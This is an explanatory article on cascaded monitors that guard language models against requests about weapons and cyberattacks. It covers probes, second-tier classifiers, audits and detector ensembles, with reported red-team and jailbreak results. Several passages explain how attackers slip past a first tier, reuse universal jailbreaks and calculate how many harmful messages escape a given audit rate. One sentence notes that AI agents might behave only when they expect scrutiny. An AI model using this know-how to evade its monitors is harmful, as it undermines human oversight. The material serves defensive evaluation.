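| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Topic classifier | Content about biology | Expert attackers |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Topic classifiers | Content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity | Expert and automated attackers |

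### A probe tested without an attacker

McKenzie and colleagues tested their cascade mainly on conversations not written to fool it. Its probe predicts whether a conversation is high-stakes, using activations from one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probe on messages generated by GPT-4o and tested it on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and chats with a model that uses tools.

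At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe found 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model found 55%. The probe used roughly a millionth as much compute as the language model, not counting the compute that produced the activations it reuses.

The cascade sent the conversations with probe scores nearest the median to a language model, then averaged the probe's score with the language model's. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second tier, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as checking all of them. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B also improved results, even though Gemma alone did worse than the probe alone. The two models must make partly different mistakes, so averaging their scores corrects some of them.

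With the strongest second tier, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade saved money but didn't improve on the language model's best result.

It's hard to infer much about deliberate misuse from this. GPT-4o both wrote the training messages and labelled the test conversations, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases. They also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. In these, humour or harmless surrounding text sometimes lowered the probe's score on high-stakes messages, and the word "emergency" was enough to cause a false alarm on a harmless one. Some of these weaknesses may be fixable, since adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the target setting significantly improved the probe's general performance.

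### A tenfold saving on recorded attacks

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built a monitor for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Its second tier was a classifier as large as the guarded model, so running it on every prompt would have roughly doubled the computation. For the first tier, they compared probes, smaller language models, and a version of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained to detect harm. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

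The two best first tiers were the retrained layer and a probe that keeps a running average of its scores across the text. The running average helps because a short harmful passage in a long prompt can otherwise go undetected. Either one cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

The first tier must escalate few harmless prompts to save that much. By the cost formula given earlier, a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the second tier can escalate up to 9.9% of them and still keep the total to 10% of what the second tier would cost alone. The retrained layer costs about 4.25% as much as the second tier, on the paper's illustrative figures, so it can escalate only about 5.75%.

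The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions, some using disguises absent from the training data. The rest were the 2,500 attacks described earlier, which were recorded against other models. The researchers averaged detection rates over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, a more useful range for a monitor than the full range that AUROC covers.

The researchers warn that an attacker who makes the first tier confident that a prompt is harmless can keep the second tier from seeing it, but nobody tested this by attacking these monitors directly. They add that even a small weakness on ordinary data could give an attacker a significant advantage if the first tier is easier to attack. Probes might also do relatively worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

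### Why a cascade can beat its stronger model

Some cascades did slightly better than their second tier alone on these recorded attacks because the first tier screened out false alarms. Researchers usually compare monitors at the same false positive rate, so a cascade that raises fewer false alarms can use a lower threshold in its second tier and catch more attacks. The made-up figures below illustrate this.

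| Monitor | Caught, out of 1,000 harmful messages | False alarms, out of 10,000 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 900 | 100 |
| Cascade with the same second-tier threshold | 895 | 60 |
| Cascade with a lower second-tier threshold | 915 | 100 |

The first tier releases 45 messages that the strong model would have flagged, 40 harmless and 5 harmful. The operator can then lower the strong model's threshold until false alarms return to 100, which catches another 20 harmful messages. The cascade therefore catches 15 more harmful messages than the strong model alone, at the same false positive rate.

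This advantage depends on the first tier rarely missing harmful messages. In the example, it missed 5, too few to matter much. An attacker who finds wording that the first tier misses can use it in every message, and lowering the second tier's threshold won't help because those messages never reach it.

Combining the two scores can also beat the stronger model alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues studied this on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score. The probe and a language-model classifier agreed less on the ranking than two language-model classifiers did, so adding the probe to a language model brought in more new information than adding a second language model.

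A cascade that averaged the probe's and the language model's scores on escalated exchanges let through fewer attacks than the language model alone, using about a hundredth of the computing. But the test again used recorded attacks. If someone develops attacks against the whole system, the successful ones will be those that fool both tiers or never reach the second, so the tiers' mistakes may become more alike.

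### Google's cascade was cheaper, but perhaps not more accurate

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every prompt, and those that scored between two thresholds went to a Gemini model with instructions for judging them.

With Flash as the second tier, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, that implies sending about 2% of prompts to Flash. When Flash checked about 8%, the cascade's reported error was lower than that of either model alone. Sending more prompts to Flash than the share that gave the lowest error made the cascade less accurate.

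The evidence for the saving is much stronger than for better accuracy. The error bars overlapped at most settings, and the researchers chose the plotted thresholds by trying them on the test data, which tends to make the best result look too good. Their error measure also weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a cascade could score better by raising fewer false alarms even if it missed more attacks.

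Cascades with Flash as the second tier did better at every cost level than those with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its own, Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed 33.9% of the newly written attack prompts, compared with 20.7% for Flash and 42.5% for the selected probe.

Kramár and colleagues call these single-attempt prompts adaptive. In an earlier version of the test, the attacking model got feedback and could try again, but it wasn't significantly more successful. The researchers also checked that the guarded model's answers were harmful, so the disguises hadn't made the requests harmless.

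The paper doesn't give the cascade's own miss rate on these prompts, and the two single-model figures don't determine it. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the probe wrongly scores 425 as harmless. If 100 of those fall below the lower threshold, the cascade releases them and sends the other 325 to Flash. Flash would miss about 67 of them at its average rate, for a total of 167. If 350 fall below the threshold, the total rises to about 366. Flash alone would miss 207. (The calculation assumes that the cascade still catches everything the probe caught, which is generous.)

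A first tier can also fail without anyone trying to fool it. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones. The selected probe, which finds the highest-scoring short stretch of text, missed 8.6% and 3.0% respectively. An operator who tested only short prompts could choose the simple probe and not discover the problem until users submitted very long ones, such as whole codebases.

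Research by Kramár and colleagues informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, but the error rates come from test datasets. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Anthropic's cascades under paid attack

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the largest tests of cascades against people trying to beat them. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $35,000. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The table compares the two cascades with two systems that ran their full classifiers on everything.

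| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
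| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first cascade guarded Claude Opus 4 and used a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second tier. The researchers set the first tier's threshold to escalate the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier tests, so about 10% of traffic went to the second tier. The cascade had almost the same vulnerability rate as the single classifier for whole exchanges and cost less than a fifth as much. However, the newer second-tier model alone cut the cost by a factor of three, so the other changes, including the use of tiers, cut it by a further factor of only about 1.8.

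No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, meaning here a single attack that got all eight questions answered in enough detail. But expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote that refers only to this cascade. So a bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that experts would fail too.

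#### The final system

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a probe instead of a language model as its first tier. It monitored production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges passed the second check. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier for whole exchanges and an eighth as much as the first cascade.

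The monitor's low refusal rate is good for ordinary users, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks the monitor misses, because a monitor that escalated nothing would refuse even fewer messages. An operator needs other evidence, such as random audits, to find out what the probe wrongly releases.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. None found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that.

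If the final system had the same true vulnerability rate as the first cascade, 198,000 queries would reveal about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If queries were independent, the chance of finding at most one would be about 48%. Even at the oldest system's rate, the average would be 3.7 and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. Attack queries aren't independent, because people reuse what works, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The final system clearly uses much less compute, and the tests showed no sign that it is less robust.

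The final score also gives the probe more influence than a simple filter would have. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the log-odds from the two tiers:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the probe's harm score is 10% and the classifier's is 95%. The log-odds are about −2.20 and 2.94, which combine to 0.11, or a final harm score of 53%. If the probe's score were 2% and the system still escalated the exchange, the final score would be only 31%, even with the classifier's score unchanged. An attacker who lowers the probe's score therefore has a better chance of avoiding the second tier and also gets a lower final score if the exchange reaches it.

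Averaging may still be worthwhile, since it reduced successful attacks in the recorded data. An operator could also use the average for ordinary cases but block any exchange with a very high second-tier score, although Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report testing such a rule.

Their vulnerability counts cover the whole system, without separating attacks that the first tier never escalated from attacks that the second tier examined and cleared. It's therefore impossible to tell whether a better first tier or a better second tier would have stopped more of them. Some failures may not have involved either model's judgement, because the team also found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks.

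### OpenAI escalates by topic

When the first tier of the ChatGPT agent monitor detects content about biology, a reasoning model classifies the content and blocks it if it falls into a dangerous category. The monitor checks users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final replies.

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to find at least 95% of biology-related content. About a quarter of what it escalated wasn't about biology (73.7% precision). On deliberately difficult cases, more than a third of the reasoning model's alarms were false (64.7% precision). OpenAI accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content.

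An attacker has to hide the subject of a request to get past a topic filter. A plausible excuse for asking about a pathogen might lower a harm score, but the request would still be about biology. However, every harmless biology question also needs a second check. The classifier's 96.0% recall was measured on ordinary-looking traffic, so it doesn't show how well the filter recognizes disguised biology questions.

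The GPT-5.6 models use a broader version of this design. Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the family, have topic classifiers that use the models' activations, as well as an updated version of OpenAI's older classifiers. Luna, the cheapest, has only the older kind. If any classifier detects a relevant topic, a second model checks the content. For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, other activation classifiers look for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If they detect any, the system pauses the reply until a separate check is complete.

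OpenAI doesn't give separate recall figures for the two tiers of this system. It does report how often the whole system caught dangerous prompts and dangerous replies in a set of difficult cases:

| Domain | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that the system caught either the prompt or the reply in the same conversation, these figures show how much the two checks' mistakes overlap. With independent mistakes, the two cybersecurity checks together would miss

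$$(1-0.749)\times(1-0.798) \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5% of conversations. They actually missed 19.4%, barely less than the reply check missed alone. The same calculation for biology gives 1.3%, against an actual 5.2%. Checking the same conversation twice evidently adds much less protection than two independent checks would, at least when both use the same system.

The second model resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that reasons about whether content violates a written policy. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the 120-billion-parameter version did no better than the 20-billion-parameter one on two moderation tests. The report also warns that this kind of reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate. For a risk with that much good training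 data, the first model might therefore be more accurate than the second.

### What expert attackers found

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked 16 people with doctorates relevant to biological safety to attack it. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the problems behind these or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, found three vulnerabilities in 40 hours, each of which let an attack past some of the defences but not all.

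The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven. Unlike ordinary users, the institute could see the monitor's reasoning and the text of its policies.

The institute had even more information when it tested GPT-5.6, including live feedback on how the classifiers labelled its attempts. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, though an outsider without that feedback would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar attacks. These results are from July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September, so the monitors on its newest models may differ.

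#### Whether the answers are still useful

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how much less capable the guarded model became under two attacks of the kind that had beaten their oldest system. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Someone using either attack to get instructions for a weapon would receive many more wrong answers.

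OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks found one that left the model's performance almost unchanged. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, while using the jailbreak, and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards running, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the defences, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but this result covers only an attack OpenAI already knew about. The jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found also appeared to leave the model's cybersecurity skills intact, so an operator can't assume that disguising a request well enough to evade the safeguards will make the model's answer worse.

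## Checks that do not rely on the first tier's confidence

A plain cascade has no further check on harmful messages that the first tier confidently releases. Operators can add checks that don't use the first tier's score, and several of these work well against attackers who send many messages or don't know about the extra check. There is much less evidence on how well they work against attackers who do know about it.

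### Random audits

An operator can send the second tier a random sample of the messages that the first tier would otherwise release. Suppose each released message has a chance $r$ of an audit, and the second tier recognizes a harmful message with probability $q$. An audit catches a given harmful message only if both things happen, which has probability $rq$, so the message escapes with probability $1-rq$. If the outcomes are independent, all of $n$ harmful messages escape with probability $(1-rq)^n$, and

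$$P(\text{at least one catch}) = 1-(1-rq)^n.$$

The first tier's score doesn't appear in the formula, so an attacker gains nothing by lowering it further. The table assumes $q$ is 80%.

| Harmful messages released | 0.1% audited | 1% audited | 10% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

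Audits add a term to the earlier cost formula:

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f c_2 + r(1-f)c_2.$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second tier and escalates 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's final system did, auditing 1% of the remaining traffic raises the total from 5.6% to about 6.5% of the compute needed to check everything with the second tier. The audits can run after the reply is sent so that users don't have to wait, but then they can't stop the reply.

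Random audits therefore suit harms that build up over many messages, such as a long hacking campaign or a jailbreak that thousands of people copy. For the jailbreak, $n$ counts everyone's messages, so the operator may discover the wording even if each person sends it only once. Audits are nearly useless when a single answer can do the damage, for example by supplying a missing step in making a weapon.

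The formula overestimates the chance of catching a copied jailbreak, because the outcomes aren't independent. Suppose 80% of disguises never fool the second tier and the other 20% always do. The chance of a catch is then $0.8 \times [1-(1-r)^n]$, which never exceeds 80% however many copies there are. Also, $q$ has to be estimated from messages that the first tier misses, which may be harder than average.

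Attackers can do the same arithmetic and find that, at a 1% audit rate, they can send 13 harmful messages if they accept a 10% risk of detection. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) analyzes the same problem for a registry that controls which AI agents may contact each other. Auditors send the registry four test requests every 15 seconds. An attacker who controls the registry and accepts a 10% risk of detection within one minute could tamper with only about 0.7% of requests. Chat monitors can't audit as intensively, because each audit examines one message out of millions.

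Since $r$ and $q$ enter only as a product, doubling the second tier's recall helps as much as doubling the number of audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to inspections of companies' data controls, and recommends better detection and better targeting over more auditors. Targeting is risky here, though, because the obvious way to target audits is by the first tier's score, which these checks are meant to avoid relying on.

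Audits also need larger samples when failures are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of the audited items fail. In the earlier example of a successful disguise, the first tier released 9,030 messages, of which 35 were harmful. If the second tier catches 80% of the harmful messages it audits, it would need about 1,480 audits for the same 99% chance of finding one.

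#### Audits in daily use at Pinterest

Pinterest has run random audits every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how a risk score helps without deciding which posts escape review. In the usual setting, each post's chance of selection is proportional to

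$$\text{views} \times (\text{risk score} + \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps every post in the draw. A language model labels the selected posts, and the estimate then gives each post a weight that corrects for its chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. The language model also cut labelling costs more than tenfold compared with human review.

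The correction keeps bias in the estimated average low even when the risk score gets worse. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the bias stayed below 0.3%, but the margin of error grew by 63%.

An operator looking for confident misses would need to change the sampling method. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, a disguised message that scores 0.001 is only 1/300 as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.30. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 raises that ratio to about 1/4. A simpler option is to reserve part of the budget for a plain random sample.

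Dobi and colleagues also warn that false alarms swamp the results when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of released messages are harmful, and the second tier catches 80% of those but also flags 0.1% of harmless messages. It flags about 0.18% of the sample, and more than half of its alarms are false. The standard correction, with $\phi$ as the false positive rate, is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate}-\phi}{q-\phi},$$

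which recovers the 0.1%. But if $\phi$ might be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, the answer ranges from 0.16% down to 0.04%. People therefore have to read the flagged messages, which at these rates means about nine messages for every four real catches.

Dobi and colleagues measured ordinary rule-breaking and didn't test their system against an adaptive attacker. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to triggered ones so that AI agents can't learn to behave only when they expect scrutiny, but it doesn't test this experimentally.

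### Asking the same model several times

Repeated sampling tests whether a model keeps giving the same answer, instead of relying on its confidence. Pandey and colleagues used this method on Apple's on-device model, drawing five samples per question and withholding the answer when the samples disagreed too much. Confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3% on 76 questions with a false premise, and accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83% on 103 factual questions.

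The system answered only 28% of the factual questions, which corresponds to 29 answers. Of these, 24 were right, whereas the model had originally got 44 right. The system therefore lost roughly 20 right answers while removing 54 wrong ones.

A cascade would escalate the other 72% of questions instead of leaving them unanswered. With five samples from a first tier that costs 5% as much as the second, the bill would come to

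$$5 \times 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.97$$

times the cost of sending everything to the second tier. A looser rule about disagreement would save more money and let through more errors. Running the five samples in parallel would reduce the delay, though not the computing.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to fool the model. A model that accepts a false premise is guessing, and guesses tend to vary between samples, but a reliable disguise produces the same wrong verdict each time. If a monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5% on a disguised message, the chance of getting at least one "unsafe" verdict in five samples is about 2.5%. Sampling might work better with a monitor that reasons before its verdict, because it may detect the disguise in some samples, but this needs testing against people who can retry with new disguises.

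### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 20% of harmful messages. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses}\mid\text{A misses}).$$

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 20% of cases. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same case 4% of the time. If B misses everything that A misses, that figure is still 20%, and B only adds overhead. The two GPT-5.6 cybersecurity checks were close to the second case. An attacker who finds one input that gets past both detectors can send it repeatedly, and then the average overlap no longer matters.

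Escalating when either detector raises an alarm can't lower recall, but two detectors that each flag 5% of harmless messages will together flag up to 10%. Averaging their scores avoids some of those false alarms, but a confident "benign" score from one detector can then cancel a correct warning from the other.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether attacks on one safety classifier can be detected by comparing its scores with those of others. After an automated attack altered 100 harmful prompts, a small safety classifier scored 49 of them as safe. Leong compared its scores with those of classifiers the attack had not targeted, and raised an alarm when the gap was larger than on 95% of clean prompts. Comparison with Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of the 49 (76%). Comparison with another small classifier flagged 46, and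 using both flagged 48. Adding a third classifier did not flag any more.

GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, also worked. It flagged 84% of the 49 prompts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones, for about $0.02 per thousand messages. The attack's alterations made almost no difference to most of the general models that Leong tested, apparently because these models judged the underlying request.

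These results are for an attacker who ignores the second detector. Leong also gave the attack full access to both detectors, using two versions of one classifier saved at different points in its training. Of 13 prompts that both versions had flagged, 6 got past both. When the attack also tried to keep the two scores close together to hide any gap, it failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of classifiers but on only 3 of 10 with another. Leong found no property of the detectors that predicted which pair would resist the attack. The samples are small, but they suggest that a second detector protects mainly while attackers can't practise on it, which makes a private one the better choice.

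#### Whether dissimilarity is worth seeking

Choosing the detectors that disagree most can favor weak ones. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested this with 24 open language models that scored computer programs, some containing deliberate backdoors. The better detectors agreed with each other more, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between skill and agreement, because they had all found the real backdoors. The weak ones disagreed because they made different mistakes.

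Choosing panels of monitors for low agreement didn't help. On attacks not used for the selection, the best single monitor scored 0.733 on a measure where guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A panel of the three most skilled monitors scored 0.723, and a panel chosen only for low agreement scored 0.068. Using monitors from different model families had no measurable benefit either.

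By contrast, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got better results by averaging a probe with a language-model classifier. Two differences may explain this. Their probe was nearly as accurate alone as the classifier, whereas many of Jha's pairs averaged a good monitor with a poor one. Their probe also used the guarded model's activations, while all of Jha's monitors worked from the same text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which overstates the gain, though equal weights did almost as well. Jha didn't test the either-alarm rule, under which a weak monitor can trigger extra checks but can't cancel a good monitor's warning. An operator should first look for a second detector that is good on its own, and then measure how many of the first detector's misses it catches.

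### Judging the reply together with the prompt

A disguised request may look harmless, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. A monitor that reads the reply can therefore catch what it missed in the prompt, and the reply is easier to interpret alongside the prompt that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' classifier for whole exchanges evaluates the prompt first, then the reply in batches as the model writes it. In a cascade, a conversation that starts below the escalation threshold can still cross it partway through the reply.

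In the paid attacks described earlier, people found about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query in this system as in the older one, which had separate prompt and reply classifiers. The newer system used 50% more computing, however. Attacks that got answers to every target question also took longer to find. People found four against the older system, which took 27 hours each on average, and one against the newer system, which took 100 hours.

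The lower rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, however. If the newer system were no better than the older one, the same number of queries would yield about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about 21% of the time. The longer search time also suggests an improvement, but it comes from one attack.

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the reply, but its judgement isn't independent of the model's. The attacker's text influences both, so one prompt can mislead both. A separate check that sees only the reply would avoid that influence, but it would lack the context needed to recognize some harmful replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that an operator could run both kinds of check, though they tested the exchange classifier alone.

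### What escalation rates can reveal

Operators can also track the share of messages the first tier escalates, or the distribution of its scores. A sudden change may mean that a new product has brought in different users, that an update has altered the guarded model's activations, or that many people are trying a crude attack.

A successful disguise barely changes the number of escalations. In the earlier example, attackers cut the first tier's recall from 90% to 30%, but escalations fell only from 1,000 to 970 out of 10,000 messages. Chance alone would move that count by about 30 in either direction on a typical day.

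Leong's experiments showed the same weakness. When the tracker monitored the scores of the classifier under attack, it detected a stream of successful evasions in only 2 of 40 runs, because those messages scored like ordinary harmless ones. When it monitored Llama Guard's scores on the same messages, it detected the stream in 14 of 40 runs, because the attack hadn't targeted Llama Guard and most of the messages still scored as dangerous.

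Even a change that affects the scores has to be fairly large to be detected. A test that compared the latest 100 scores with a reference sample was reliable only when about 20% of traffic changed. In a simulation, methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a 4% change, but took more than 900 messages. Harmful messages made up only 0.5% of the traffic in the example above, which is well below both figures.

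Variety in harmless traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong mixed creative writing, code and long conversations into the harmless traffic, the false alarm rate of the 100-score test rose from 4% to 23%. Setting the threshold on similarly mixed traffic brought the rate down to 3%.

Tracking is better at exposing technical faults. Leong found that three reasoning models returned no readable score on any of 100 inputs when limited to 16 tokens, because they used up the tokens before reaching a verdict. With OpenAI's o3, about half of simple harmless prompts got a score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with attack text needed 117. Software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would release some of the messages it was meant to stop. Counting empty verdicts would reveal the fault immediately.

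### Auditing past traffic

A failure at Anthropic shows the limits of simple counts and the value of stored records. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a classifier for biological risks did not run on an internal channel for contractor feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations through the channel. A setting meant for internal testing had switched off both blocking and alarm logging. An alarm count for the channel would have been zero for almost a year, but the team had not included the channel in its earlier risk review.

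Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could scan them later with Claude Sonnet 5. Staff then read 62 flagged conversations that didn't come from authorized testing and found no misuse that had given anyone practical help.

Later scans can use a stronger model than live checks, take more time, and examine a user's conversations together, which may expose a request spread over several messages. When an operator learns of a new way to disguise requests, it can also search the records for earlier uses. In 2025, Anthropic introduced protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse that included offline classification, a bug bounty and outside threat intelligence to find jailbreaks that its live classifiers had missed. It still lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5.

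The scan can only find messages that its own model can detect and that the operator has kept, and privacy rules or customer contracts may limit how long the operator can keep them. The scan also runs after the user has received the answer. The operator can close the account, retrain the first tier on the missed messages and stop others from using the same disguise, but it can't take the information back.
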